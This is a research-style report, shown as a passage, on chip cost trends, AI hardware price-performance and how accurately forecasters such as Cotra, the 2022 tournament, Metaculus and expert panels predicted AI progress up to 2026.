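| 22 nanometres, 2012 | 18% | 13% |
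| 14 nanometres, 2014 | Not included | 19% |

The 2012 chart shows progress slowing. The 2015 chart lowers the earlier figures, so the latest figure looks like an acceleration. Flamm thinks Intel probably changed how it measured density. It once counted the transistors on real chips, but seems to have switched to a theoretical figure that leaves out the extra space real designs need for wiring.

Intel may still have done better than most. It sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, so it could spread the cost of its masks over many chips. But its advantage didn't last. The 2015 chart projected a further 41% fall for the 10-nanometre generation, which would have been about 21% a year if the chips had arrived at the end of 2017. Intel didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019. Even if the 41% was right, the delay cut the yearly fall to about 10%.

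### Quality adjustment and processor prices

Economists have studied this question using the prices of finished processors. The official US index of these prices fell by 38% a year from 2000 to 2009, but by only about 4% a year from 2010 to 2014. Economists disagree about how much of this slowdown was real.

The official index followed the price of each processor model while it was on sale. This worked when Intel cut the prices of old models as it launched better ones, but Intel later mostly left old prices alone. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, describe a $182 processor from 2015 that ran at 2.7 gigahertz. In 2017 Intel replaced it with a 3.0 gigahertz model at the same price. Neither model's price changed, so an index that only follows existing models shows no fall, although a buyer got 11% more speed for the same money.

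Quality adjustment tries to correct this. Economists fit an equation that relates the prices of many processors to their features, then estimate how much the price of an unchanged set of features fell. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, measured quality with a standard speed test. They found that prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% in the official index, which suggests that the decline in prices had hardly slowed.

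Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, repeated the calculation for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official index. They got a similar result, but it depended on which quality measure they used.

| Measure of quality | Estimated fall per year, 2009–13 |
|---|---|
| Speed on one task at a time | 45% |
| Speed on many tasks at once | 30% |
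| Both speeds, plus cores, power use, graphics and other features | 9% |

Three Intel processors show why. They cost $117, $339 and $999, but all score between 71 and 73 on the one-task test. On the many-task test they score 132, 183 and 328, mainly because they have two, four and eight cores. In an equation that includes only the one-task score, the three count as equally good. If the mix of models on sale then changes, a change in features can appear as a change in price.

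Sawyer and So tried all 512 combinations of their nine measures, and the average fall was 14% a year. The one-task test gave the largest fall. Byrne and colleagues reply that buyers want performance, and that an equation built on technical features such as clock speed doesn't capture improvements in design. That is a fair objection to relying on clock speed alone, but it doesn't justify leaving out the number of cores, which buyers pay for.

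Flamm also tested their claim that Intel's list prices had become a poor guide to what people paid. He compared list and shop prices for 163 processors and found no change in the relationship after 2006. But shops are a small part of the market, and nobody outside Intel knows what discounts its largest customers received.

The best estimate is probably close to that of the Bureau's new method, a fall of about 11% a year from 2009 to 2017. The official index therefore exaggerated the slowdown, but most of it was real. Weak competition may explain some of it, since Intel raised its profit margins from 2010 while its rival AMD struggled.

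### What the industry expected

Chipmakers and their suppliers planned together using the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its figures were partly forecasts and partly goals, because suppliers used them to decide what equipment to have ready.

| Expectation | What followed |
|---|---|
| The 2001 roadmap: clock speeds of about 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and nearly 29 in 2016 | About 4 gigahertz in both years |
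| Intel, 2005: wafers 450 millimetres across at the 22-nanometre generation, to bring processing costs back down | The generation arrived in 2012 on 300-millimetre wafers, and the larger ones never entered production |
| Intel, 2007: a new generation every two years | True until 2014, but the next one took about five years |
| Intel, 2016: a new kind of device working alongside silicon transistors within four or five years | The leading chips of 2026 still rely on silicon transistors, in a new shape |

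The roadmap forecast a clock speed of 29 gigahertz, about seven times the actual 4 gigahertz. It gave no ranges, but no sensible range around 29 would have included 4. The failure of the forecast larger wafers to arrive matters more for cost, because larger wafers had offset rising processing costs in the past.

Forecasts could also be too pessimistic. Anyone in the early 1990s who extended the old three-year cycle would have been too pessimistic, because coordination through the roadmap helped to speed it up. The last row of the table is also partly a pessimistic forecast that failed. Holt made it when some of Intel's own engineers thought conventional silicon would stop shrinking within about five years.

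### Memory

Memory chips are the clearest example of how prices can diverge from manufacturing progress. DRAM, a computer's usual working memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The part that holds the charge can't shrink much further without becoming unreliable. Manufacturers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, avoided a similar problem by stacking cells in layers. Even the fast memory built into processors has nearly stopped shrinking, and Or-Bach dates this to the 5-nanometre generation.

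The fall in DRAM prices slowed too. By Flamm's figures, prices fell by about 46% a year in the late 1990s. South Korean export prices, which cover most of the world's DRAM, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by about 2% a year until the end of 2016. Harder manufacturing was only one possible reason. By 2011 three companies had 80–90% of the market, which makes it easier to keep prices up. Trade disputes had already slowed the fall in prices between 1985 and 1995, when memory cells were still shrinking quickly.

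In 2026 memory is scarce and prices have risen sharply because companies are buying so much of it for AI data centres. The processors there use high-bandwidth memory, which takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Each gigabyte of it therefore displaces about three that could have gone into phones and computers. Manufacturers can't quickly make up the shortfall because new factories take years to build.

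A forecast of falling memory prices will look too optimistic if judged against 2026 prices, because a surge in demand has caused a shortage. Factories haven't become worse at making memory, and the shortage can end when new factories open or demand drops. Prices in 2026 are therefore a poor measure of technical progress and a poor basis for predicting prices in the 2030s.

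## Did slower hardware gains put AI models' cost inputs outside their ranges?

Mostly they did not. Transistors have nearly stopped getting cheaper, but the amount of computation a dollar buys has kept rising because AI chips do more with each transistor. It has risen about as fast as Ajeya Cotra assumed in 2020, or faster, and faster than forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected. Hardware fell most clearly short of Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020.

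### More computation from the same transistors

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor uses much of its silicon to handle unpredictable instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that companies use to train most AI models, uses more of its silicon for arithmetic. Since 2017 Nvidia's GPUs for data centres have also had tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

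Chips can also work with shorter numbers. Scientific software often stores each number in 32 or 64 bits, but AI models still work well with rounded numbers, so developers moved to 16 bits, then to 8 and in some cases to 4. An 8-bit number takes half as much memory as a 16-bit one, and the circuit that multiplies it is less than half the size. A chip of the same size can therefore do at least twice as many calculations.

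Larger chips help because less data has to travel between separate chips. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, for example, join two big pieces of silicon so that they work as one, though this doesn't make the silicon cheaper. Cotra estimated that communication made up 70–80% of a GPU's cost, and that designs that kept data closer to the arithmetic could cut total costs to about a third. She expected another factor of two from moving to 8-bit numbers. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes both estimates.

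Some of these gains can happen only once. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves the number of bits three times, which improves price-performance about eightfold. If price-performance normally doubles every 2.5 years, that equals seven and a half years of progress. Developers can't halve 4-bit numbers many more times, so a forecaster who extends the recent trend for decades is assuming that engineers will find other gains to replace these.

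### From a 20-fold fall to a doubling time

Forecasts describe the same trend in different ways, so they need converting before anyone can compare them. When the price of a calculation halves, price-performance doubles. The doubling time is the number of years divided by the number of doublings.

In the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, the organisers told some respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, halving about every 2.3 years. They then asked how much less AI would have progressed if the cost had fallen only 5-fold, halving about every 4.3 years. The median answer was 50% less, according to AI Impacts. These respondents therefore considered cheaper hardware important, but the factor of 20 came from the organisers and was not the respondents' forecast.

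The figure was reasonable, though other measurements were available. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that price-performance had recently grown only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI later examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found faster growth.

| What is measured | Period | Doubling time in years | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
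| Processors, by AI Impacts | Six to eight years before the estimate | 3.0–4.8 | 4- to 10-fold |
| The GPUs with the best price-performance each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 10-fold |
| All 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 17-fold |
| GPUs used in machine learning research | 2006–2021 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 28-fold |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 54-fold |

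The ranges in brackets give each measurement's uncertainty (90% for the last row, 95% for the others). Epoch AI thought the 2.46-year figure was the best guide to the underlying trend up to 2021, because the faster growth for machine learning GPUs might only reflect laboratories starting to buy better ones. It also considered a doubling time below two years implausible on that evidence.

The newest measurement nevertheless shows performance per dollar doubling in less than two years. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation, and found that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year. That measurement covers a short period, but a longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300, a chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Its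 performance per dollar is therefore roughly 37 times the P100's, which is a doubling every 1.7 years over nine years.

Price-performance grew very unevenly. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024 it rose by only 6% a year, a rate at which it would take 12 years to double. It then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips took over the market. Anyone who scored a hardware forecast in mid-2024 would probably have called it too optimistic, and might have reached the opposite verdict 18 months later.

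Epoch AI multiplies the number of calculations a chip can do by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many calculations on numbers half as long does not count as a gain. A developer who also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers during these three years would have seen calculations per dollar nearly double every year.

Measured by 32-bit calculations alone, price-performance has probably fallen. In Epoch AI's hardware data, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the processor in the GB300, does 80 trillion of these calculations a second, 19% more than the older H200's 67 trillion. The newer chip also costs more. This matters little to AI companies, which rarely need 32-bit arithmetic for most of a model's work, but it would matter to a forecaster whose question specified it.

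Prices also depend on the buyer. Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the price-performance of the GB300, a gap equal to about two years of progress. This is largely because Google designs the chip itself and pays only what its manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. Purchase prices are also only part of the cost of using a chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that they leave out electricity, cooling and buildings.

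### Cotra's inputs

Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report estimated how many calculations a developer could buy for a dollar when training a model. She started from the rental price of Nvidia's V100, about $1 an hour, and assumed that training would use a third of the chip's theoretical speed. Her figure for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations per dollar. In her forecast, that number then doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches a limit of 10²⁴. Reaching the limit would take 53 years at that pace, so it hardly affects the forecast before the late 2070s.

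Cotra chose a doubling time of 2.5 years as a compromise between two trends. From about 2008 to 2018, doubling had taken three to four years, but the older, faster trend had lasted for decades, through several changes of technology. She also expected a one-off gain from chips designed for AI. She described her hardware figures as unusually unstable because she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts.

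*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that hardware would probably improve more slowly over the next 50 years than Cotra forecast. Most of those years are still to come, but the early evidence favours Cotra. Her 2.5-year figure almost exactly matches the 2006–2021 trend, and the trend since 2023 is faster.

Cotra's figure for 2025 is harder to judge. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit calculations a second. At a third of that speed, it does 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, which matches her figure if the chip rents for $3 an hour. Smaller cloud companies typically charged $2–3 an hour in 2025, so the forecast was close to right or slightly too low.

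For 2026 her assumptions imply about 5.3 × 10¹⁷. An H100 reaches this if it rents for $2.25 an hour, and the newer B200, which is a little over twice as fast, reaches it at about $5. A customer who pays $3 an hour for an H100 in 2026 gets less computation per dollar than forecast, while one who pays $4 for a B200 gets more. Rents also depend on demand, so when chips are scarce, even an old one can become more expensive to rent though its performance hasn't changed.

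The forecast looks much too low when compared with chip purchase prices. By Epoch AI's measure, a dollar spent on chips at the end of 2025 bought about 90 billion 16-bit calculations a second. Running at a third of full speed for four years, a dollar's worth of chips would do 3.7 × 10¹⁸ calculations. If servers, electricity and buildings double the cost, a dollar buys about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations, more than four times Cotra's figure.

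In 2022 Cotra multiplied her figure for 2025 by 9.5, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, for three reasons: the A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100, big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's speed instead of a third. Together, these changes give a factor of 6 to 13.5. Judging by rental prices, the 2022 figure now looks somewhat too high. To match it at half speed, an H100 would have to rent for 47 cents an hour, but a company that paid only a third of the ordinary $2–3 would still pay about 70 cents to $1.

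Cotra gave single values for these inputs, not ranges, so strictly speaking none of them can be a slow or a fast miss.

### The tournament's inputs

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants for ranges. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 superforecasters answered each question corresponding to Cotra's inputs. These questions were separate from the tournament's questions about AI benchmarks.

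One question was about the lowest retail price of a given amount of computing power at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar converted the answers into Cotra's units, which gave a 2024 median of 7 × 10¹⁷ calculations per dollar and a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. The answers for 2024 and 2050 together imply a doubling time of 4.1 years, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years.

The superforecasters expected slow progress partly because of physical limits, a possible war over Taiwan and the slower fall in prices since 2010. Their question was about widely used processors in general, so they had less reason than Cotra to count savings specific to AI, such as shorter number formats.

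Hadshar reports that Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance for 2023 was already outside the 90% range for 2024, with computing cheaper than forecast. The miss was partly avoidable, because some forecasters had used outdated prices and so predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did. Rental prices would put the outcome inside the range, since an H100 at $2.50 an hour gives about 4.8 × 10¹⁷, but the question was about retail prices.

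The implied doubling time also looks too long so far. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 years is below the range, as is the upper end of its uncertainty, 2.3 years. But the forecast is an average up to 2050, so a long slowdown could still offset a few years of fast gains early on. The 2.95-year trend for the best GPUs would be inside the range.

### Sandberg's brain emulation and Kurzweil's $1,000

Anders Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model estimates when someone could first emulate a human brain by running a working copy of it on a computer. It treats both the future price of computing and the amount of computing an emulation would need as uncertain. In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had cited past doubling times of 1.7 years for simple instructions per dollar and 2.3 years for floating-point calculations per dollar, the kind of calculations AI uses. These figures describe past trends,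 not the later model's range, so they can't settle whether hardware gains fell outside it. But the 2.3-year trend has continued almost unchanged, so gains probably haven't been slower than the model's range allowed.

An error in the hardware trend would have little effect on this model anyway. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed range from about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, if copying how neurons fire is enough, to 10²⁵ if the emulation has to include the chemistry inside them. That ten-million-fold gap equals 23 doublings, or 58 years of progress at 2.5 years per doubling.

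Kurzweil's forecast has no such uncertainty. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Kurzweil wrote that about $2,000 worth of chips could do 2 billion of these calculations a second in 1997. If that number doubled every year, it would reach the brain's level by 2020, after 23 doublings, and he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by then.

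In 2020 a $699 gaming card did about 30 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, or roughly 43 trillion per $1,000. Kurzweil's forecast was nearly 500 times higher. Calculations per dollar had doubled about 15 times since 1997, or once every 1.5 years, which is fast by most standards but far short of once a year.

Counting calculations that use fewer bits narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit calculations a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit ones. Kurzweil's forecast would come true between about 2035 and 2045, depending on which we count and whether price-performance doubles every 1.7 or 2.5 years. He gave no range, but a sensible one would hardly have included a delay of 15 to 25 years.

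Hans Moravec's similar forecast came true early, largely because he thought a brain needed 2,000 times less computing power than Kurzweil did.

| Forecast | Central value | Stated range | Outcome by purchase price | Outcome by another measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020: calculations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | None | Well above the forecast | About equal, by rental price |
| Cotra in 2022: the same | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | None | Somewhat below | Well below, by rental price |
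| Cotra: doubling time from 2025 | 2.5 years | None | Faster since 2023 | About equal, on the 2006–2021 trend |
| Tournament: calculations per dollar in 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | Above the range | Inside, by rental price |
| Tournament: doubling time, 2024–2050 | 4.1 years | 2.6–7.5 years | Faster than the range so far | Inside, on the trend for the best GPUs |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's past trends | 1.7 or 2.3 years | None | Close to 2.3 years | 1.7 years, on the trend since 2023 |
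| Kurzweil: calculations a second for $1,000 in 2020 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | None | Nearly 500 times below | Still about 60 times below in 2025, with 4-bit numbers |

### What a hardware shortfall would do to a forecast

Suppose Cotra's critics had been right and price-performance doubled every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5. Over ten years it would grow 7-fold instead of 16-fold, so each dollar would buy less than half as much computation as expected. At that rate, the 16-fold gain would take 14 years.

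But spending and algorithms change too. In models of this kind, as Epoch AI explains for its own version, spending multiplied by price-performance gives the amount of computation available. Multiplying that by the gain from better algorithms gives "effective" computation, which determines how capable the AI can be. If all three inputs double every 2.5 years, which is close to Cotra's assumptions, effective computation doubles 12 times in ten years. With the slower hardware, it doubles about 10.9 times in that period and reaches the original target after 11 years, so the delay is one year rather than four.

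Spending has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance implies that training computation grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the 5-fold growth that Epoch AI measures separately. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, about eight months of growth would make up for the whole ten-year hardware shortfall.

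The tournament's forecasters expected much less spending. Their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a range from $10 million to $70 million. Hadshar gives Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 as $60 million, which would become $210 million a year later at the measured rate. The superforecasters' answers imply that spending would then grow by 6.4–11% a year until 2050. Even at the top of that range, the most expensive run would cost only about $1 billion in 2050. On the measured trend, runs passed that level in 2026 at the latest. Epoch AI's 2023 range for annual growth, 34–91%, was also too low for the years since.

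Algorithms have also improved faster than forecast. Cotra expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every 2 to 3.5 years, whereas a threefold yearly gain means a halving every seven or eight months. She started from a study of image recognition that found a halving every 16 months, then assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on broader tasks. Astral Codex Ten explains that later research suggested efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain. The superforecasters, who were asked only about image recognition, gave a median halving time of 1.6 years and a range of 1.5 to 3.4 years.

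At three times a year instead of Cotra's 1.3, a single year of unexpected algorithmic progress would hide a decade of slow hardware.

The price of using AI reflects all these influences. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Chips that improve 1.49-fold a year can account for only about a sixth to a quarter of that, measured in doublings. The rest comes from better algorithms, competition between companies and other savings. A forecaster who used the falling price of AI services to check a hardware input would therefore greatly overestimate how fast hardware is improving.

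### Does a model deserve credit for errors that cancel?

The main errors in Cotra's model all made AI seem further away, so they didn't cancel out. The tournament's inputs were wrong in the same direction. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that putting them into Cotra's model lowers the chance that the computation for transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) would be affordable by 2050 from about 46% to about 20%. Most of the drop comes from the tournament's forecasts of slower growth in spending and price-performance, both of which have so far grown faster than its ranges allowed.

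If price-performance had stalled, fast-growing spending would have hidden it, and the model's total could still have looked accurate. There is a case for giving the model credit even then, because people use it mainly for its final answer, and one reason to build a forecast from several parts is that independent errors partly cancel. If three inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of two over a decade, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 when the errors are independent, but by a factor of 8 when they are all in the same direction. A modeller who expected the errors to partly cancel and gave the total a suitable range has done the job well.

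Sometimes the inputs also offset each other because companies respond to slow hardware gains. A company that wants a better model can buy more chips or put more researchers to work on efficiency. Modellers deserve credit for the result if they included that response, but not if they drew each input separately and happened to overestimate hardware gains and underestimate spending.

The difference matters when the model is used for later years, because the inputs have different limits. Cotra assumed that spending on a single training run would stop growing quickly once it reached about 1% of the largest economy's yearly output, which for the United States is now around $300 billion. If spending started at $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every 2.5 years, it would reach that level in the mid-2040s. If it grew 3.5-fold a year from Epoch AI's estimate for 2023, it would do so around the end of 2030.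 Further growth would then have to come almost entirely from algorithms and cheaper computation, and a hardware error that fast spending growth had offset would begin to show in the total.

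## How strong is the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress?

The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress is good for test scores and mathematics, but much weaker for AI progress in general. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave fairly low chances to results that AI systems reached within three years, but those results came from a few related questions. A larger set of AI forecasts showed no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress, and people who forecast AI's progress during 2025 were about right on most of the tests they considered.

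### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a tournament in which 169 participants spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long passages of text. The fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did, by score, in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that each group had put on what happened:

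| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the chances given to a result at least that good, and a stated range leaves out results given less than a 10% chance, then progress was faster than the superforecasters' range three times and the experts' range once. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was hardly an error.

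The four results can be combined using Fisher's method, a standard way of combining such figures. If the results were independent, well-calibrated forecasters who gave the experts' probabilities would do this badly about 13% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those who gave the superforecasters' probabilities. So even on generous assumptions, the case against the experts is modest.

The four results are not independent, though. Better language models raised all three test scores, and better mathematical reasoning helped with both MATH and the Olympiad. If one unforeseen advance explains all four results, they are closer to a single surprise, to which the superforecasters gave a chance of about 10% and the experts about 25%. Good forecasters quite often see events happen that they thought this unlikely. The participants also underestimated spending on computing, but that is partly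 the same surprise, since the spending helped produce the better models.

Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they weren't gloomy about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000.

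The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules.

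### A larger set of questions

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from an earlier contest on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias, since outcomes fell in the upper and lower parts of the forecast distributions about as often as they should.

But Prieto found that the direction of the error depended on the type of question. AI scored higher on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than expected. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome usually fell below its 10th percentile, not just below its median.

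Some of the questions on which the crowd expected too much had little to do with AI. Several were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and Prieto notes that some of the top machines had no graphics chips. Others were about the number of papers over six months, which depends heavily on conference deadlines. Removing such questions would make the remaining forecasts look more cautious. But most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how people forecast once AI began to attract much more money and attention.

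### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI analysed answers from 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench tests machine learning research on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. SWE-Bench Verified tests programming, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

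| Question | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
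| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, almost exactly the rate expected of well-calibrated forecasts. But only about a third of respondents gave ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

The largest benchmark error was 20 percentage points, on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave and suggests two causes. Some hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

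The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate overall, but it combined two opposite errors. Two of the starting scores changed to account for OpenAI's o3 model. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. One of Epoch AI's writers predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by December. A sudden jump in a benchmark score can lead people to expect too much, at least for a while.

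Revenue was the biggest surprise. The starting figure was several months old, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents were also too confident that the public would worry about AI, as public concern about technology hardly rose.

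Respondents also underestimated one type of risk. OpenAI rates how far its models could help with dangerous activities, and respondents gave a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI judged that the models met that standard. They also met the higher standards for hacking and autonomy, which respondents had considered 60% and 65% likely.

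### Forecasts for 2026

The organisers repeated the exercise for 2026, with new questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* set a closing date of 25 January. Most answers can't be scored until the year ends.

Some results are already available from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel began with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

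In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The gap between 14% and 33% sounds worse than it was. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. The earlier leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it is more plausible when many models take the test and only the best score counts.

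The panel was also too cautious about METR's measure of task length. In spring 2026, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. Measured in doublings, that was almost nine-tenths of the growth the median expert had expected by December. Much of the growth had probably happened before the survey opened, so panel members were partly underestimating what AI could already do.

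The panel's experts probably overestimated the growth of robotaxis. Their median forecast was that robotaxis would provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, when Waymo was giving over 150,000 rides a week. Waymo now gives about half a million a week, which would be a little under 1% if the total number of trips hasn't changed much. The share would have to grow about eightfold from there to match the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains that he expected 2.2% because new services have to deal with manufacturing and regulation in one city after another.

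### Mathematics in 2026

The panel's clearest underestimate was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, its experts typically gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one.

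About a year later, AI had helped solve two. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

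*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That may well meet the standard in the panel's question, which counts AI's help if five specialists would call the work original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

Yet the question is still open. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. A "yes" by the end of 2027 is therefore almost impossible. The experts who gave a 10% chance will probably be scored as slightly too optimistic, even though AI produced the mathematics well before they expected.

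The rule also makes the forecasts hard to interpret. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of the rule, but 40% for 2030, and suspects that it lowered other people's answers too. The rule matters less for later dates. A straight line between the panel's answers for 2030 and 2040 puts the median date in mid-2038. If we subtract two years for the rule, the typical expert expected a solution around mid-2036, about ten years later than it came.

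A smaller group of forecasters was also surprised by how soon this happened, though their question was stricter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI working independently will solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. The Riemann proof doesn't meet the independence condition because Alpöge guided Claude.

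Panel members who gave low chances argued that these problems need deep new concepts, which the AI of 2025 didn't seem able to produce. Those who gave high chances pointed to Olympiad medals and rising benchmark scores, and for mathematics this evidence proved more reliable. The panel's median forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 now looks cautious too, although an AI's success with a mathematician's guidance doesn't directly show how it would score on a test.

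### Are benchmarks too narrow?

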